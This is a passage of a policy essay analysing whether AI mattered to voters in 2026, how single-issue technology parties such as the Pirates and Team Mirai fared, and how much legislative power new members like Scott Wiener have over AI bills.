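Many Democratic campaigns believed that criticizing technology companies would help them. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) found such messages in paid advertising in 136 federal and governors' races, with estimated spending of $60 million. For 2020 to 2024, it had found only two advertisements that mentioned Big Tech. Tech Oversight, which advocates stricter rules, argues that more than 130 campaigns were unlikely to have made the same mistake, because campaigns test their messages before paying to broadcast them.

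Tech Oversight's findings are reasonable evidence of what campaign managers expected, but weaker evidence about AI safety. The most common advertisements linked technology companies and data centers to the cost of living or to corruption in Washington. A voter who disliked an $80 billion tax break for data centers may have no opinion about safety tests for advanced models. Tech Oversight also doesn't compare these candidates with similar Democrats who never mentioned technology, and those Democrats were winning in 2026 too.

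The AI super PACs' own advertising is even weaker evidence, because much of it was about other issues. Researchers collected over 175 of the advertisements by August and found that most did not discuss AI as an issue (Arizona Capitol Times, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that AI and cryptocurrency groups' advertisements in the Illinois primaries mainly promised to fight Donald Trump and support liberal policies. People who voted for a candidate after seeing such an advertisement were not expressing a view on AI regulation.

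Polls give different impressions of how much AI mattered to voters, depending on the question. In an NBC exit poll that Gage cites, 56% of voters rated AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their choice. In an October New York Times/Siena poll that let people name any issue as the most important in deciding their vote, fewer than 0.5% named AI or data centers, while 22% named the economy. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll the same month, 3% picked AI as the country's most important problem. In *Was this the AI election?*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) cited the two October polls and concluded that AI was a real issue but not the main one.

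The numbers are compatible because a voter can call several issues major factors but can name only one as the most important. Even in the exit poll, more people cited corruption, the cost of living and the war with Iran than AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #85*). Asking about AI by name also reminds people of it, and most people who have just voted can somehow connect their choice to an issue in the news.

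An exit poll can't show how anyone would have voted if AI had not come up. The 56% would include a loyal Democrat who was angry about data centers but whose vote didn't change because of them, and a Republican who wanted more data centers built. Because the question combined AI with data centers, the poll also can't separate worry about electricity bills from worry about catastrophic accidents. To measure the effect on votes, a pollster would need to interview the same people before and after they heard the candidates' positions, or randomly vary the positions in an experiment.

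In local ballot measures, which isolate one question, voters opposed data centers nearly every time. That opposition didn't always carry over to votes for candidates. In a Republican congressional primary in Utah, Karianne Lisonbee made incumbent Blake Moore's position on a large data center a central issue. Moore stressed the national security value of data centers and called for local people to have a say, and he won.

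Carson's argument that AI matters politically doesn't depend on it being a top issue for most people, because he says politics is about "stitching together intense voters". Hashim and colleagues compare AI with abortion and gun safety, which were never among most voters' main concerns but have decided close elections. If one voter in 200 chose a candidate on AI alone, that might settle a primary as close as Foushee's, but it would not have closed Bores's four-point gap.

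## Parties and independents elected on one issue

Alex Bores and Scott Wiener ran for Congress as Democrats. In other countries, people with one overriding concern about technology have founded their own parties, and several have won seats in national parliaments. Their chances depend heavily on how a country turns votes into seats.

### Votes and seats

Most legislators in the United States and Britain are elected by plurality voting, in which each district has one seat and the candidate with the most votes wins it. A party with 7% support in every district would win no seats. Under proportional representation, which the Netherlands uses, the same party would get about 7% of the seats, provided it met any minimum vote share required by law (4% nationally in Sweden, 5% in Germany).

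The French political scientist Maurice Duverger described two effects of plurality voting in 1951. The mechanical effect, described above, is that small parties get a smaller share of seats than of votes. This leads to the psychological effect, in which voters who like a small party see that it can't win and choose the less bad of the two large ones. Donors and ambitious candidates make the same calculation. A small party can escape both effects if its supporters live close together, as Scottish nationalists do.

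Britain's Green Party took 15% of the vote in the 1989 European election, which Britain held under plurality rules, and won no seats. By 1999 Britain had switched to proportional representation for European elections, and the Greens won two seats with about 6%.

### How large parties respond to a new issue

Duverger's theory doesn't explain why some new parties keep growing under proportional rules while others collapse. Bonnie Meguid, in *Competition Between Unequals* (2005), looked for the answer in how large parties responded to green and radical-right parties in Western Europe between 1970 and 2000. A large party can ignore a new party's issue, adopt a similar position, or take the opposing one. Each response affects how much voters care about the issue and which party they trust on it.

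| Large party's response | Attention to the issue | Party that voters trust on it | New party's vote |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ignores it | Falls | No change | Falls |
| Absorbs it | Rises | The large party | Falls |
| Opposes it | Rises | The new party | Rises |

A large party can hurt a rival by attacking a new party, because the attacks can help the new party take the rival's votes. In Meguid's account, the French Socialists helped the National Front by attacking it in the 1980s, and the Front took many of its votes from the mainstream right. Adopting a new party's issue works best early, before voters firmly associate the issue with that party. After the Greens' 1989 result, both large British parties talked more about the environment, and the Greens got about 0.5% at the 1992 general election.

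Meguid was explaining votes, but a party's founders may care more about policy. They have succeeded if a large party takes over their issue and passes the law they wanted, even if they lose every seat. If the large party adopts their language but doesn't pass the law, they have lost their seats without changing policy.

### The Pirate parties

Rick Falkvinge, a Swedish software entrepreneur, founded the first Pirate Party in January 2006. It wanted to loosen copyright, abolish patents and protect privacy online, and it got 0.6% in that year's national election. In April 2009 a Stockholm court sentenced four men behind the file-sharing site The Pirate Bay to a year in prison. The party's membership roughly tripled within weeks, and in June it won 7.1% of the Swedish vote for the European Parliament. Pirate parties elsewhere had their best years later.

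| Country | Peak | Later result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sweden | 7.1% and two seats, European Parliament, 2009 | 2.2% and no seats, 2014 |
| Germany | 8.9% and 15 seats, Berlin state parliament, 2011 | 1.7% and no seats, 2016 |
| Iceland | 14.5% and 10 of 63 seats, national parliament, 2016 | 3.0% and no seats, 2024 |
| Czechia | 10.8% and 22 of 200 seats, lower house, 2017 | 9.0% and 18 seats, including two Greens, 2025 |

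The German Pirate Party entered four state parliaments in 2011 and 2012 and reached 13% in one national poll. Its members then argued with each other in public, often about the party's positions on subjects other than the internet. In June 2013 Edward Snowden revealed mass surveillance by American and British intelligence agencies. The news drew attention to the party's main issue, but the Pirates still won only 2.2% in the federal election three months later.

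The Czech Pirates lasted longest, probably because they became a general reform party. They campaigned against corruption, and one of them became mayor of Prague. They joined the national government in 2021, and their leader, Ivan Bartoš, a technologist, took charge of digitalization. His ministry launched an online system for building permits in July 2024. It worked so badly that the prime minister dismissed him that September, and the party left the government. Voters still returned the party to parliament a year later.

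The Pirates' effect on law is harder to establish than their electoral support. In the clearest case, a minor one, Iceland's parliament repealed its blasphemy law in 2015 by passing a bill from the Pirates, who then held three seats.

In July 2012, the European Parliament rejected the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement (ACTA), a treaty on enforcing intellectual property rights, by 478 votes to 39. Supporters also credit the Pirates with this defeat. The two Pirate members had campaigned against the treaty for years, but their votes didn't decide the result, and large street protests the previous winter seem to have mattered more. Poland's government suspended ratification after the protests, although no Pirate sat in Poland's parliament.

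The large parties' behavior fits Meguid's theory fairly well. Most of the European Parliament eventually opposed ACTA, and in 2011 the Green group, which included the Swedish Pirates, adopted a copyright policy close to the Pirates' own. A Swedish voter who cared about the internet had less reason to vote Pirate in 2014 than in 2009.

### Reda and European copyright law

Felix Reda, then known as Julia Reda, won the German Pirates' only seat in the European Parliament in 2014. Germany's constitutional court had just struck down the 3% minimum for European elections, so the party was able to win the seat with 1.4% of the vote. Reda was 27 and had studied politics and communication, so he counts as a committed advocate rather than a technically expert candidate.

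Reda joined the Green group, which gave him a share of its committee work. For each report, a committee appoints a rapporteur, the member who drafts the text and negotiates it with the other parties. The political groups bid for these jobs with points they receive according to their size. In late 2014 Reda became rapporteur for a report on how the EU's 2001 copyright directive was working. Only the European Commission, the EU's executive, can propose legislation, so Parliament's report could only advise it on what to propose.

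Reda's January 2015 draft called for a single EU-wide copyright title, a shorter copyright term, and exceptions that would apply in every member state. One exception would let researchers use computers to analyze any text they were entitled to read. Members proposed 556 amendments. The negotiated version softened the language on the copyright term and replaced the call for a single title with a request for a study. The legal affairs committee approved it by 23 votes to 2.

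One of the amendments instead recommended restricting commercial use of photographs of buildings and artworks in public places. More than half a million people signed a petition against it, and the full Parliament deleted the passage in July 2015 before approving the report by 445 votes to 65. Photographers kept their existing rights, but Reda's proposal to extend those rights to every EU country also failed.

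The Commission proposed a new copyright directive in September 2016. It included some exceptions of the kind Reda wanted, along with two provisions he opposed. One gave press publishers a new right over online uses of their articles. The other made large platforms responsible for infringing uploads, and critics expected this to force platforms to install automatic filters. Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat and lawyer, was the rapporteur for most of the negotiations. Reda negotiated for the Greens and became the best-known opponent of the filters.

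In July 2018 Parliament voted 318 to 278 against starting final negotiations on Voss's text. It approved an amended version in September. The last vote came in March 2019, after protests in dozens of cities. A motion to let members vote on individual changes, including deletion of the platform article, failed by five votes, 312 to 317. Some members then said they had pressed the wrong button. Their corrections would have reversed the result, but such corrections don't change the outcome of a vote. The directive passed by 348 to 274.

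Several ideas from Reda's 2015 draft survived in weaker or narrower form:

- Research organizations may mine text and data they can lawfully access, and contracts can't take that right away. Anyone else may do so unless the copyright owner opts out.
- A faithful copy of a public-domain painting gets no new copyright.
- Users of large platforms have a guaranteed right to upload quotations, criticism and parody.

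The data-mining provision turned out to be more important than it seemed in the 2015 debate, because it covers much of the copying involved in training AI models. The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires developers of general-purpose models to respect copyright holders' opt-outs from the provision.

Reda can't take sole credit for any of this. Universities, libraries and technology companies wanted the data-mining exception, and Britain had already passed a narrower one in 2014. But Reda, the only member from a party with 1.4% of one country's vote, wrote the Parliament's first position on the subject. Four years later he lost the main fight, though he nearly got the most disputed article removed from the law.

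### Team Mirai in Japan

Takahiro Anno, an AI engineer and science fiction novelist, came fifth in the 2024 election for governor of Tokyo. He founded Team Mirai ("Team Future") in May 2025. Two months later, the party won 2.6% of the list vote for the upper house of the Diet, Japan's parliament. That gave it one seat, which Anno took.

This was cheap by American standards. The party's headquarters spent 186 million yen in 2025, or about $1.2 million, according to 日本時事新聞's *チームみらい本部、初の収支報告で支出1億8619万円 ネット広告に4096万円* (2026). That is about a sixth of what one super PAC spent against Bores in a single district. The party spent 41 million yen on online advertising and another 45 million on the deposits Japan requires from candidates.

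In the lower house election of February 2026, Team Mirai won 11 seats, more than twice its target of five. Estimates of its list vote range from 3.8 million to 3.97 million. Asia Times (2026) reported the higher figure, which is 6.9% of the list vote. Japanese voters cast one ballot for a district candidate and one for a party list, so we can compare how the same parties fare under each system. According to Jiji Press' *Table of Seat Tallies in Japan Lower House Election (Final)* (2026), the ruling Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) won 249 of the 289 district seats, or 86%, but only 67 of the 176 list seats. All 11 of Team Mirai's seats came from the lists, partly because it chose to run in few districts.

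The party lost two more seats because of its inexperience. It dropped its top candidate in the Kinki region during the campaign, after learning that he had worked for a company whose executives had been arrested over accounting fraud. The two candidates left on that list were also running in districts, and neither got the 10% of the district vote needed to qualify for a list seat. The seats went to other parties, as Asia News Network's *Japan’s ruling party cedes 14 Lower House seats to other parties* describes.

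Most of these voters may have chosen Team Mirai for reasons other than AI. It was the only party to oppose a cut to the consumption tax, and Shimizu, in *A confidence vote that reshaped Japanese politics*, links its gains to that position and to its constructive tone. Anno told 조 (2026), in *일본 정당 팀미라이 대표 안노 타카히로*, that the tax pays for social security and that future generations would have to pay for a cut. The party also promised lower social insurance premiums and help for parents. By 2026 it had a fairly full program, with technology as its identity. It wants investment in AI and wider use of it in government, so its success is little evidence of whether AI safety appeals to voters.

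Team Mirai's small size limits its influence in the Diet. It has 11 members in the lower house and one in the upper house, but a member needs 20 supporters to introduce a bill in the lower house and 10 in the upper house, or more if the bill costs money. The LDP holds over two-thirds of the lower house and doesn't need Team Mirai's votes there. Anno may have had more bargaining power in December 2025, when he was the party's only member and the government was looking for support in the upper house. He voted for the government's supplementary budget after the LDP agreed to a list of measures on digital government.

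Since then, the party has worked mostly through persuasion. Anno and the LDP's Masaaki Taira lead a study group on AI and democracy with 18 members from seven parties. Its recommendations, AIと民主主義に関する超党派勉強会's *立法府機能強化に向けた提言* (2026), are mostly about the Diet's working methods. The group wants AI tools for the staff who draft bills, fewer faxes, remote attendance for members who are ill or caring for a baby, and laptops and tablets with internet access in the main chamber. In a 2019 international survey, 40 of 53 parliamentary chambers already allowed such devices. Almost all of these changes require money or the agreement of the other parties rather than a new statute.

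Three months after the group delivered its proposals to the speakers of both houses, the LDP drafted its own plan to allow tablets in the chamber, with limits on their internet use. Anno cheered the news on X, according to J-CAST ニュース's *安野貴博氏、自民の本会議場タブレット案に「うおおおおお」 7月には超党派で提言* (2026), although the large party had adopted his small party's idea in a weaker form. He had told 조 that seats are only a means, and that his greatest success would be for other parties and local governments to use his party's systems. One of those systems explains pending bills in plain language and collects comments, and Team Mirai's members have used those comments in questions to ministers.

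Anno's technical skill is clearest in his scrutiny of spending. In late November 2026, during a live broadcast, he used AI tools to build a replacement for a government advice chatbot in about an hour. The government had spent 540 million yen, or several million dollars, on the original, according to TV Asahi's *5.4億円の行政相談システム AI活用1時間で作成できたと問題提起* (2026). The comparison flatters him because a prototype is not a secure public service, but few legislators could have made the point. It is unknown whether the government will change how it buys software.

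Team Mirai may soon have fewer seats to compete for. On December 1, 2026, the lower house passed a bill to abolish 31 of the 176 list seats while keeping all the district seats. All four expert witnesses opposed it, including those the ruling parties had recommended, according to News On Japan's *Lower House Passes Bill to Cut 31 Parliamentary Seats*. The bill will probably become law, because its three sponsors have a majority in both houses, according to Xinhua's *Japan's ruling bloc, DPFP agree to cut 31 lower house seats* (2026). If Team Mirai kept the same share of list seats, it would have about nine instead of 11 (11 × 145 ÷ 176), though the bill also changes how seats are allocated.

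### Independents who won a district

Richard Taylor won a single-seat district on one issue under plurality rules. In 2000, health officials closed the emergency department at Kidderminster Hospital, in the English Midlands, and moved its work to Worcester. Taylor, a retired doctor from the hospital, ran for Parliament the next year to get the department reopened. He won 58% of the vote and beat the sitting Labour member, a junior minister in the government that had backed the closure, by more than 17,000 votes.

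Conditions were unusually favourable for Taylor. The closure affected nearly everyone in the district and hardly anyone outside it, and the local campaign group already had seats on the council. Labour could not adopt the campaign's position without reversing its own decision. The Liberal Democrats did not field a candidate, so voters opposed to the closure had one obvious choice. Taylor held the seat in 2005 with a smaller share of the vote and lost it in 2010, when the Liberal Democrats ran against him. The emergency department never reopened. Labour had a majority of more than 160 after the 2001 election and didn't need his vote.

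In 2022, six Australian climate independents took wealthy city seats from the conservative Liberal Party, with money from Climate 200, a fund that collected about A$13 million from some 11,000 donors. They also campaigned on political integrity and the treatment of women. All six trailed the Liberal on first choices, but won because Australian voters rank the candidates and most Labor and Greens supporters had ranked the independent above the Liberal. Under plurality rules, the same first choices would have elected none of them, although some Labor voters would presumably have switched to the independent to defeat the Liberal.

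### What an American candidate can take from this

A new American party can't win seats in Congress the way the Pirates and Team Mirai won theirs. With 3% or 7% of the vote it would get no seats, and in a close district it may help elect the large party its supporters like less. The nearest substitute is a primary, because a candidate can seek a large party's nomination without its leaders' approval, and 35% or 40% of the vote may be enough in a crowded field. That is still more than twice the best national result of any Pirate party.

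Congress also has no equivalent to Reda's position as rapporteur, because the majority party controls its committees. In the European Parliament, even a small group is entitled to write some reports.

A candidate could win an American district the way Taylor won, but only on a local issue, such as a proposed data center. The risk of a catastrophe from advanced AI is spread across every district, so the voters most worried about it are unlikely to form a majority in any of them. Ranked ballots would help a candidate who is many voters' second choice. Maine uses them for congressional elections, but most states don't.

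Meguid's theory of absorption probably applies here, though she tested it on European parties. An opponent who attacks an issue draws attention to its champion, while one who agrees removes the reason to vote for the champion. Micah Lasher co-sponsored Bores's AI law and then beat him in a race where voters who wanted regulation could choose either man. Absorption is bad for the candidate, but a donor who wants the law more than the seat may find it worth paying for a credible challenge that makes the eventual winner adopt the issue, as long as the winner keeps working on it afterwards.

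## How much power a new member has over technology bills

Scott Wiener had been in the California Senate for seven years when he became its budget chair in 2024. According to KQED's *California lawmakers take on AI regulation with a host of bills*, the post arguably made him the best-placed person in the state capitol to pass an ambitious AI bill with funding. In January 2027 he enters the U.S. House with no chairmanship and less seniority than about three quarters of his colleagues. We can roughly estimate how much that will limit him from fifty years of congressional records.

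### How the Legislative Effectiveness Score works

The political scientists Craig Volden and Alan Wiseman devised the score and run the Center for Effective Lawmaking, a joint project of the University of Virginia and Vanderbilt University. For every member since 1973, they count how many of the bills the member sponsored reached each of five stages: introduction, action in committee, action beyond committee, passage by the chamber, and enactment.

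More important bills earn more points. According to the Center for Effective Lawmaking's *Methodology*, a commemorative bill, such as one renaming a post office, earns 1 point at each stage it reaches. An ordinary substantive bill earns 5, and a "substantive and significant" one earns 10. The researchers identify significant bills mainly by how much Congressional Quarterly, a specialist news service, wrote about them.

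At each of the five stages, the researchers divide the member's points by the whole chamber's total. They add the five shares and multiply the sum by a fifth of the number of members, which makes the average score 1.

Suppose a chamber has ten members. One of them introduces two ordinary bills, which go nowhere, and one significant bill, which becomes law.

| Stage | Whole chamber's points | This member's points | Share |
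| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Introduced | 200 | 20 | 0.10 |
| Action in committee | 50 | 10 | 0.20 |
| Action beyond committee | 40 | 10 | 0.25 |
| Passed the chamber | 25 | 10 | 0.40 |
| Became law | 20 | 10 | 0.50 |

The shares add up to 1.45, which gives a score of 1.45 × 10 ÷ 5 = 2.9, nearly three times the average. A colleague who introduces four ordinary bills and gets a hearing for one has 20 points at the first stage and 5 at the second, for a score of (0.10 + 0.10) × 10 ÷ 5 = 0.4. The later stages affect the score most because few bills reach them.

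Since 2021, a member has also earned points when someone else's law contains a large part of the member's text. The researchers detect this overlap by comparing five-word sequences.

The score covers only bills the member sponsors. It leaves out amendments, private persuasion and bad bills the member helped to stop. A badly drafted AI law earns as many points as a good one. The Center for Effective Lawmaking can't calculate scores until a Congress has ended, so there are none yet for 2025 and 2026.

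### Majority status, chairs and seniority

Party control makes a large difference in the House. In the Congress of 2023 to 2025, minority members had an average legislative effectiveness score of 0.55, majority members 1.44 and committee chairs 2.47, according to Volden and Wiseman's *Highlights from the New 118th Congress Legislative Effectiveness Scores*. The gaps were smaller in the Senate, where the same groups averaged 0.88, 1.11 and 1.51.

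The groups behind these averages overlap, since every chair belongs to the majority and most have served for a long time. To separate the effects, *Do Effective State Legislators Become Effective Lawmakers in Congress?* (Bucchianeri, Volden and Wiseman, 2020) compares House members from 1973 to 2018 while holding other characteristics constant.

| Difference between two otherwise similar members | Difference in score |
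| --- | --- |
| Chairs a committee | 3.01 |
| Chairs a subcommittee | 0.74 |
| Belongs to the majority party | 0.46 |
| Has served one more term | 0.06 |

By these estimates, being in the majority is worth nearly eight terms of seniority, and chairing a committee about fifty. Long service helps mainly because it can lead to a chairmanship. Chairing a committee may not account for all of the difference, because parties may give the posts to members who were already good at passing bills.

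Committee chairs are also weaker than they used to be. From 2023 to 2025, each chair had an average of 1.05 of their own bills become law, the lowest figure since the data begin. Volden and Wiseman trace the decline to changes in the mid-1990s that moved power from committees to the majority party's leaders.

First-term members can still get bills passed. The average newcomer in 2023 to 2025 introduced fewer than 20 bills, and fewer than two passed the House and less than one became law. Twelve newcomers scored at least 50% above the level expected for their position. The most successful, New York Republican Mike Lawler, introduced 58 bills. Seven passed the House, one became law, and the text of one more was included in another member's law. Jill Tokuda, a first-term Democrat from Hawaii, got two bills enacted while her party was in the minority. More than 70% of the bills she introduced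 concerned Hawaii.

Members who don't hold a chairmanship often do best by getting their text into a bill that has to pass. Joaquin Castro, a Texas Democrat, introduced 30 bills in the same Congress. Only one passed the House and none became law on its own, but other laws included much of the text of ten of them, and several of those ten went into the annual defense act. He had the sixth-highest score in the House while in the minority. In a study listed in the Center for Effective Lawmaking's *Working Paper Series*, Mary Kroeger and colleagues found that more bills now become law inside other measures than on their own.

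According to the same series, members who attract cosponsors from the other party get more of their bills through, whether they are in the majority or the minority. Members score highest with a balanced agenda, neither scattered over many subjects nor devoted to one. This is only a limited warning to candidates who run on AI, because the score adds up bills on every subject. Someone who went to Congress only to pass an AI law would accept a low score if the law passed. But a member who also works on veterans' care or ports has more to trade with colleagues.

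### Experience before Congress

Previous service in a state legislature helps if the legislature resembles Congress. Political scientists rate legislatures for professionalism, which means long sessions, full salaries and plenty of staff. Bucchianeri and colleagues found that House members from a fairly professional legislature, rated 0.4, were about 10% more effective than members who had never served in a state legislature and about 20% more effective than those from part-time "citizen" legislatures.

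California's legislature usually ranks as the most professional state legislature. At a professionalism rating of 0.6, a former member has an advantage of about 0.22 points by the same estimates (0.553 × 0.6 − 0.116). That equals the advantage from between three and four terms of seniority, but is less than a third of the advantage from chairing a subcommittee.

Someone who was unusually effective in a professional state legislature may do even better in Congress, but the evidence for this additional effect is weak. The estimate is barely larger than its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. Hakeem Jeffries is one example of the pattern. He exceeded expectations during his six years in the New York State Assembly and then in each of his first three terms in Congress, all in the minority.

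It is unclear whether former congressional aides, who already know how a bill moves, have a similar advantage. More than a dozen of about 80 newcomers elected in 2022 had worked as congressional staff, according to Roll Call's *Familiar faces of the next Congress* (2022), and LegiStorm's *Former congressional staffers to return as representatives* counted 14 elected in 2024. Neither source compared the former aides' later records with those of other members. The nearest evidence comes from the states, where Eric Hansen and Sarah Treul found that experience in government and politics gave legislators no consistent advantage in passing bills.

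A new member can also hire experienced staff. *How Experienced Legislative Staff Contribute to Effective Lawmaking* (2018) found that new members and committee chairs gained the most from veteran aides. According to LegBranch's *Staff recruitment, retention, compensation and benefits; and chair term limits*, effectiveness had no measurable relationship with the size of the legislative staff or the staff budget.

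### Who gets onto the committees that handle AI

Each party in the House has a steering committee, led by the party's top leaders, that matches members with committee seats. Newcomers submit their preferences and lobby its members. The full party approves the choices, and the House votes to make them official.

The most sought-after committees usually go to members who have waited. House Democrats treat Energy and Commerce, Financial Services, Appropriations, Ways and Means, and Rules as exclusive, meaning a member who gets one normally gives up other committees. Science, Space, and Technology is much easier to join, but it can't write rules for most commercial uses of AI.

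Other committees handle parts of the subject. Judiciary covers copyright and many questions of legal liability, and Foreign Affairs covers export controls on advanced chips. Armed Services handles military AI and drafts the annual defense act. Daniel notes that it has a subcommittee for cyber and "innovative technologies". A comprehensive AI bill may therefore need several chairs to agree, while a narrow bill about military contracts may need only one chair's agreement.

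Relevant training seems to help new members get seats on the less popular committees. George Whitesides, a former NASA chief of staff, and Luz Rivas, an electrical engineer, joined the Science Committee as new members in January 2025. Three physicians who entered the House as Democrats that month, Herb Conaway, Maxine Dexter and Kelly Morrison, got seats on Veterans' Affairs, which oversees a large hospital system. None of them got a seat on Energy and Commerce, which handles most other health policy. Jay Obernolte, who has a master's degree in artificial intelligence, joined Energy and Commerce at the start of his second term.

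### Whether expertise gives committee members power

Thomas Gilligan and Keith Krehbiel developed the best-known argument that expertise gives legislators power. In a 1987 paper, they assumed that legislators care about what a law achieves but can't be sure what a given bill will do. Some members can find out by studying the subject, which takes effort, and the chamber can reward that effort by letting their committee's bill pass without amendments.

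A simplified version of their model shows why a chamber might accept this even from a committee it disagrees with. Suppose the chamber wants a result of 0 on some scale. Every bill is equally likely to land one point above or one point below its target, and only someone who has studied the subject knows which. If nobody has studied it, the chamber aims for 0 and always misses by 1. The model measures harm as the square of the miss, so the harm is 1² = 1.

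Suppose a committee of specialists can get exactly the result it wants, which is 0.5. If the chamber passes the committee's bill unchanged, the harm is 0.5² = 0.25. The chamber does better by trusting informed people whose aims differ somewhat from its own than by guessing. If the committee wanted 1.5, the harm would be 2.25, and the chamber would be better off guessing.

The theory therefore predicts that chambers will put members with relevant training on committees, because they can study the subject with less effort, and will trust them most when their aims are close to the majority's. A computer scientist with moderate views on AI would have more influence than an equally knowledgeable one who wanted to halt the largest training runs, because technical knowledge doesn't remove colleagues' suspicion that an expert is steering them.

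In *Legislating in the Dark* (2015), James Curry argued that party leaders and committee chairs hold most of the useful information. Curry had worked in a House office and interviewed members and aides. He found that ordinary members have too little time and staff to study most bills, so they depend on what their leaders tell them. Leaders can exploit this by releasing a long bill shortly before the vote or by emphasizing the parts members will like.

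Much of the information Curry describes is about the bill and the bargaining over it, such as which provision the leaders added overnight and what they promised in return. A computer science degree doesn't give a member that information, though it helps those who see the draft in time to object, usually because they sit on the right committee or the chair chooses to consult them. The falling number of laws per chair suggests that party leaders have taken power from the committees where specialists work.

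### The records of Obernolte, Foster and Lieu

Three technically trained members have worked on AI and related subjects for years. Obernolte, a California Republican, entered the House in 2021. Bill Foster, the physicist from Illinois, first entered in 2008, lost his seat in 2010 and returned in 2013. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat with degrees in computer science and law, entered in 2015 and joined his party's leadership as caucus vice chair in 2023. The table tracks some of their main technology measures.

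| Measure | Member's position at the time | How far it got |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Obernolte's AI Advancement and Reliability Act (2024), to give a federal AI testing center a basis in law | Majority; chaired a Science subcommittee | Science Committee approved it; no House vote |
| Foster's amendment to end a ban on federal spending on national patient identifiers (2019) | Majority | House adopted it, 246 to 178; the final spending law kept the ban |
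| Foster's Improving Digital Identity Act (2021) | Majority; chaired a Science subcommittee | Oversight Committee approved it in 2022; no House vote |
| Lieu's Hack Your State Department Act (2019), to let outside researchers report security flaws | Majority | Passed the House; no Senate vote |
| Lieu's National AI Commission Act (2023) | Minority; party leadership | No committee vote |
| Lieu's bill to keep AI from launching nuclear weapons without human control (2023) | Minority; party leadership | No committee vote |

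None of the six became law in the form its sponsor proposed, though most bills by members without technical training fail too. The four introduced while the sponsor's party was in the majority all got at least a favorable committee or House vote, and the two introduced in the minority got neither. A bill's official history can also understate its sponsor's influence. The defense act Congress passed in December 2024 included a statement of policy on human control of nuclear decisions. It is weaker than the ban Lieu had proposed, and others had also pushed for human control, so he can claim only part of the credit.

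The most prominent work by Obernolte and Lieu, their AI task force, produced no binding rules. The task force had 24 members, half from each party, and published 89 recommendations in December 2024. It could not send a bill to the House floor, so every recommendation still had to go through the ordinary committees.

Obernolte had a stronger position in 2025, when his party controlled Congress and he sat on Energy and Commerce. He supported a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, and the committee put it into the Republicans' main budget bill. The House passed the bill by a single vote, but the Senate then removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1. The right committee seat and a must-pass bill were enough to get the moratorium through the House, but a House member has little control over the Senate.

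He has since worked on the FRONTIER Act with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat who also sits on Energy and Commerce. Having sponsors from both parties on the relevant committee usually helps a bill, but the act had not become law by early December 2026.

### What Wiener can do in his first term

Wiener has set himself a much harder task than most of these. In *Rep-elect Wiener urges "very strong action" on AI in new Congress* (Lotz, 2026), he calls on Congress to act within its first 100 days. He wants to block recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems, until strong safeguards exist, and perhaps permanently. He would also cap the computing power companies use for research and training, and create "a real regulator".

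His other proposals are closer to what he did in California. He wants whistleblower protections, mandatory testing and audits, and a way to shut a system down, according to Newsroom America's *Wiener, elected to Pelosi's San Francisco seat, vows quick push* (2026). During the campaign, he also promised to extend California's net neutrality rules nationwide (Mission Local, 2026).

Many Democrats want to act too. In September 2026, 107 of them asked the Republican speaker to cancel a recess and vote on AI safeguards, according to Stan (2026), in *Action, not vacation*. Their leader, Jeffries, called on lawmakers that month to "act urgently" (ABC News, 2026, *House Democratic Leader Jeffries calls on lawmakers to 'act urgently' on AI*). After the election, the party was already working on its bills, according to Wilkins (2026), in *New Democratic Congressional Majority Preparing Barrage of AI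 Legislation*. This makes an AI law more likely but Wiener less essential to it, because dozens of more senior members will have their own bills, and a chair who wants an AI bill will usually prefer to sponsor it.

The large Democratic majority also weakens Wiener's bargaining position. Democrats nominated Jeffries for speaker by 251 votes to 11, according to Mesa's *Democrats' AI Dilemma* (2026). A party with about 260 members can lose around 40 of them and still pass a bill, so a newcomer gains little by threatening to vote no. If the majority were only two or three, any determined member could hold up a bill until the leaders made concessions. Pho's *Scott Wiener was the AI-safety world's congressional pick* (2026) similarly cautions that his California record doesn't guarantee him power over AI in Congress.

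Wiener will need support from some people who have opposed his legislation before. Zoe Lofgren, who is seeking the Science Committee chair, criticized SB 1047, Wiener's first AI safety bill, in 2024 and signed a letter with other California Democrats asking the governor to veto it. Ro Khanna, whose proposal for a federal AI regulator Wiener now supports, also signed the letter. SB 53, the narrower law that followed, may have made Wiener easier to work with, but a cap on computing power would go much further than either bill.

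Wiener has said he would seek a seat on a select committee on AI if Democrats form one. A select committee is temporary, and its powers depend on the resolution that creates it. The Center for American Progress' *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* proposes one with members from both chambers to deal with the automation of AI research.

House Democrats have given newcomers such seats before. When they created a select committee on climate change in 2019, three of their nine members on it were in their first term, including Sean Casten, the former energy executive. But that committee could only investigate and recommend. Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on Energy and Commerce, had argued that it was unnecessary, and he is now next in line to chair Energy and Commerce again. The House has occasionally given a select committee more power, as in 2002, when it let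 one assemble the bill that created the Department of Homeland Security. Wiener's influence would depend heavily on which model the House followed, since a committee like the one on climate would give him publicity and early information but no vote on a bill's text.

Any bill must then get past both the Senate, where Democrats will need Republican votes, and the president. To override a veto, they would also need about 30 Republicans in the House. Donald Trump has called the risk of an AI catastrophe a "hoax". Wiener describes himself as only "cautiously optimistic". Even in September, when both parties seemed more willing to regulate AI, McDaniel (2026) warned in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* that progress might be slow.

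The most realistic first-term achievement is probably a smaller provision inside a larger law, as with Castro's ten bills. Protection for whistleblowers at AI companies or a testing requirement for models the military buys could fit in the defense act. Wiener would need a cosponsor on the Armed Services Committee, ideally a Republican, and the Rules Committee would have to allow the amendment. A ban on recursive self-improvement has almost no chance of passing that way while the president opposes it.

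Wiener may have more influence if Congress negotiates over preemption. Republicans such as Obernolte want one federal standard in place of state AI laws, and many Democrats want federal safety rules, so each side has something to offer the other. Wiener opposes broad preemption. If negotiators agreed to override some state rules and keep others, they would have to decide which parts of SB 53 survive, and he knows that law better than anyone else in the House.

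## Whether technical training changes votes and laws

Scott Wiener, who may know SB 53 better than anyone else in the House, is a lawyer. Jay Obernolte, Bill Foster and Ted Lieu have technical degrees and have struggled to turn their technology bills into law. Four people are too few to show whether technical training matters, because they also differ in party, seniority and committee seats. Political scientists have compared much larger groups of legislators but have mostly studied lawyers, insurance agents and manual workers rather than scientists.

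### Lawyers voting on lawsuits

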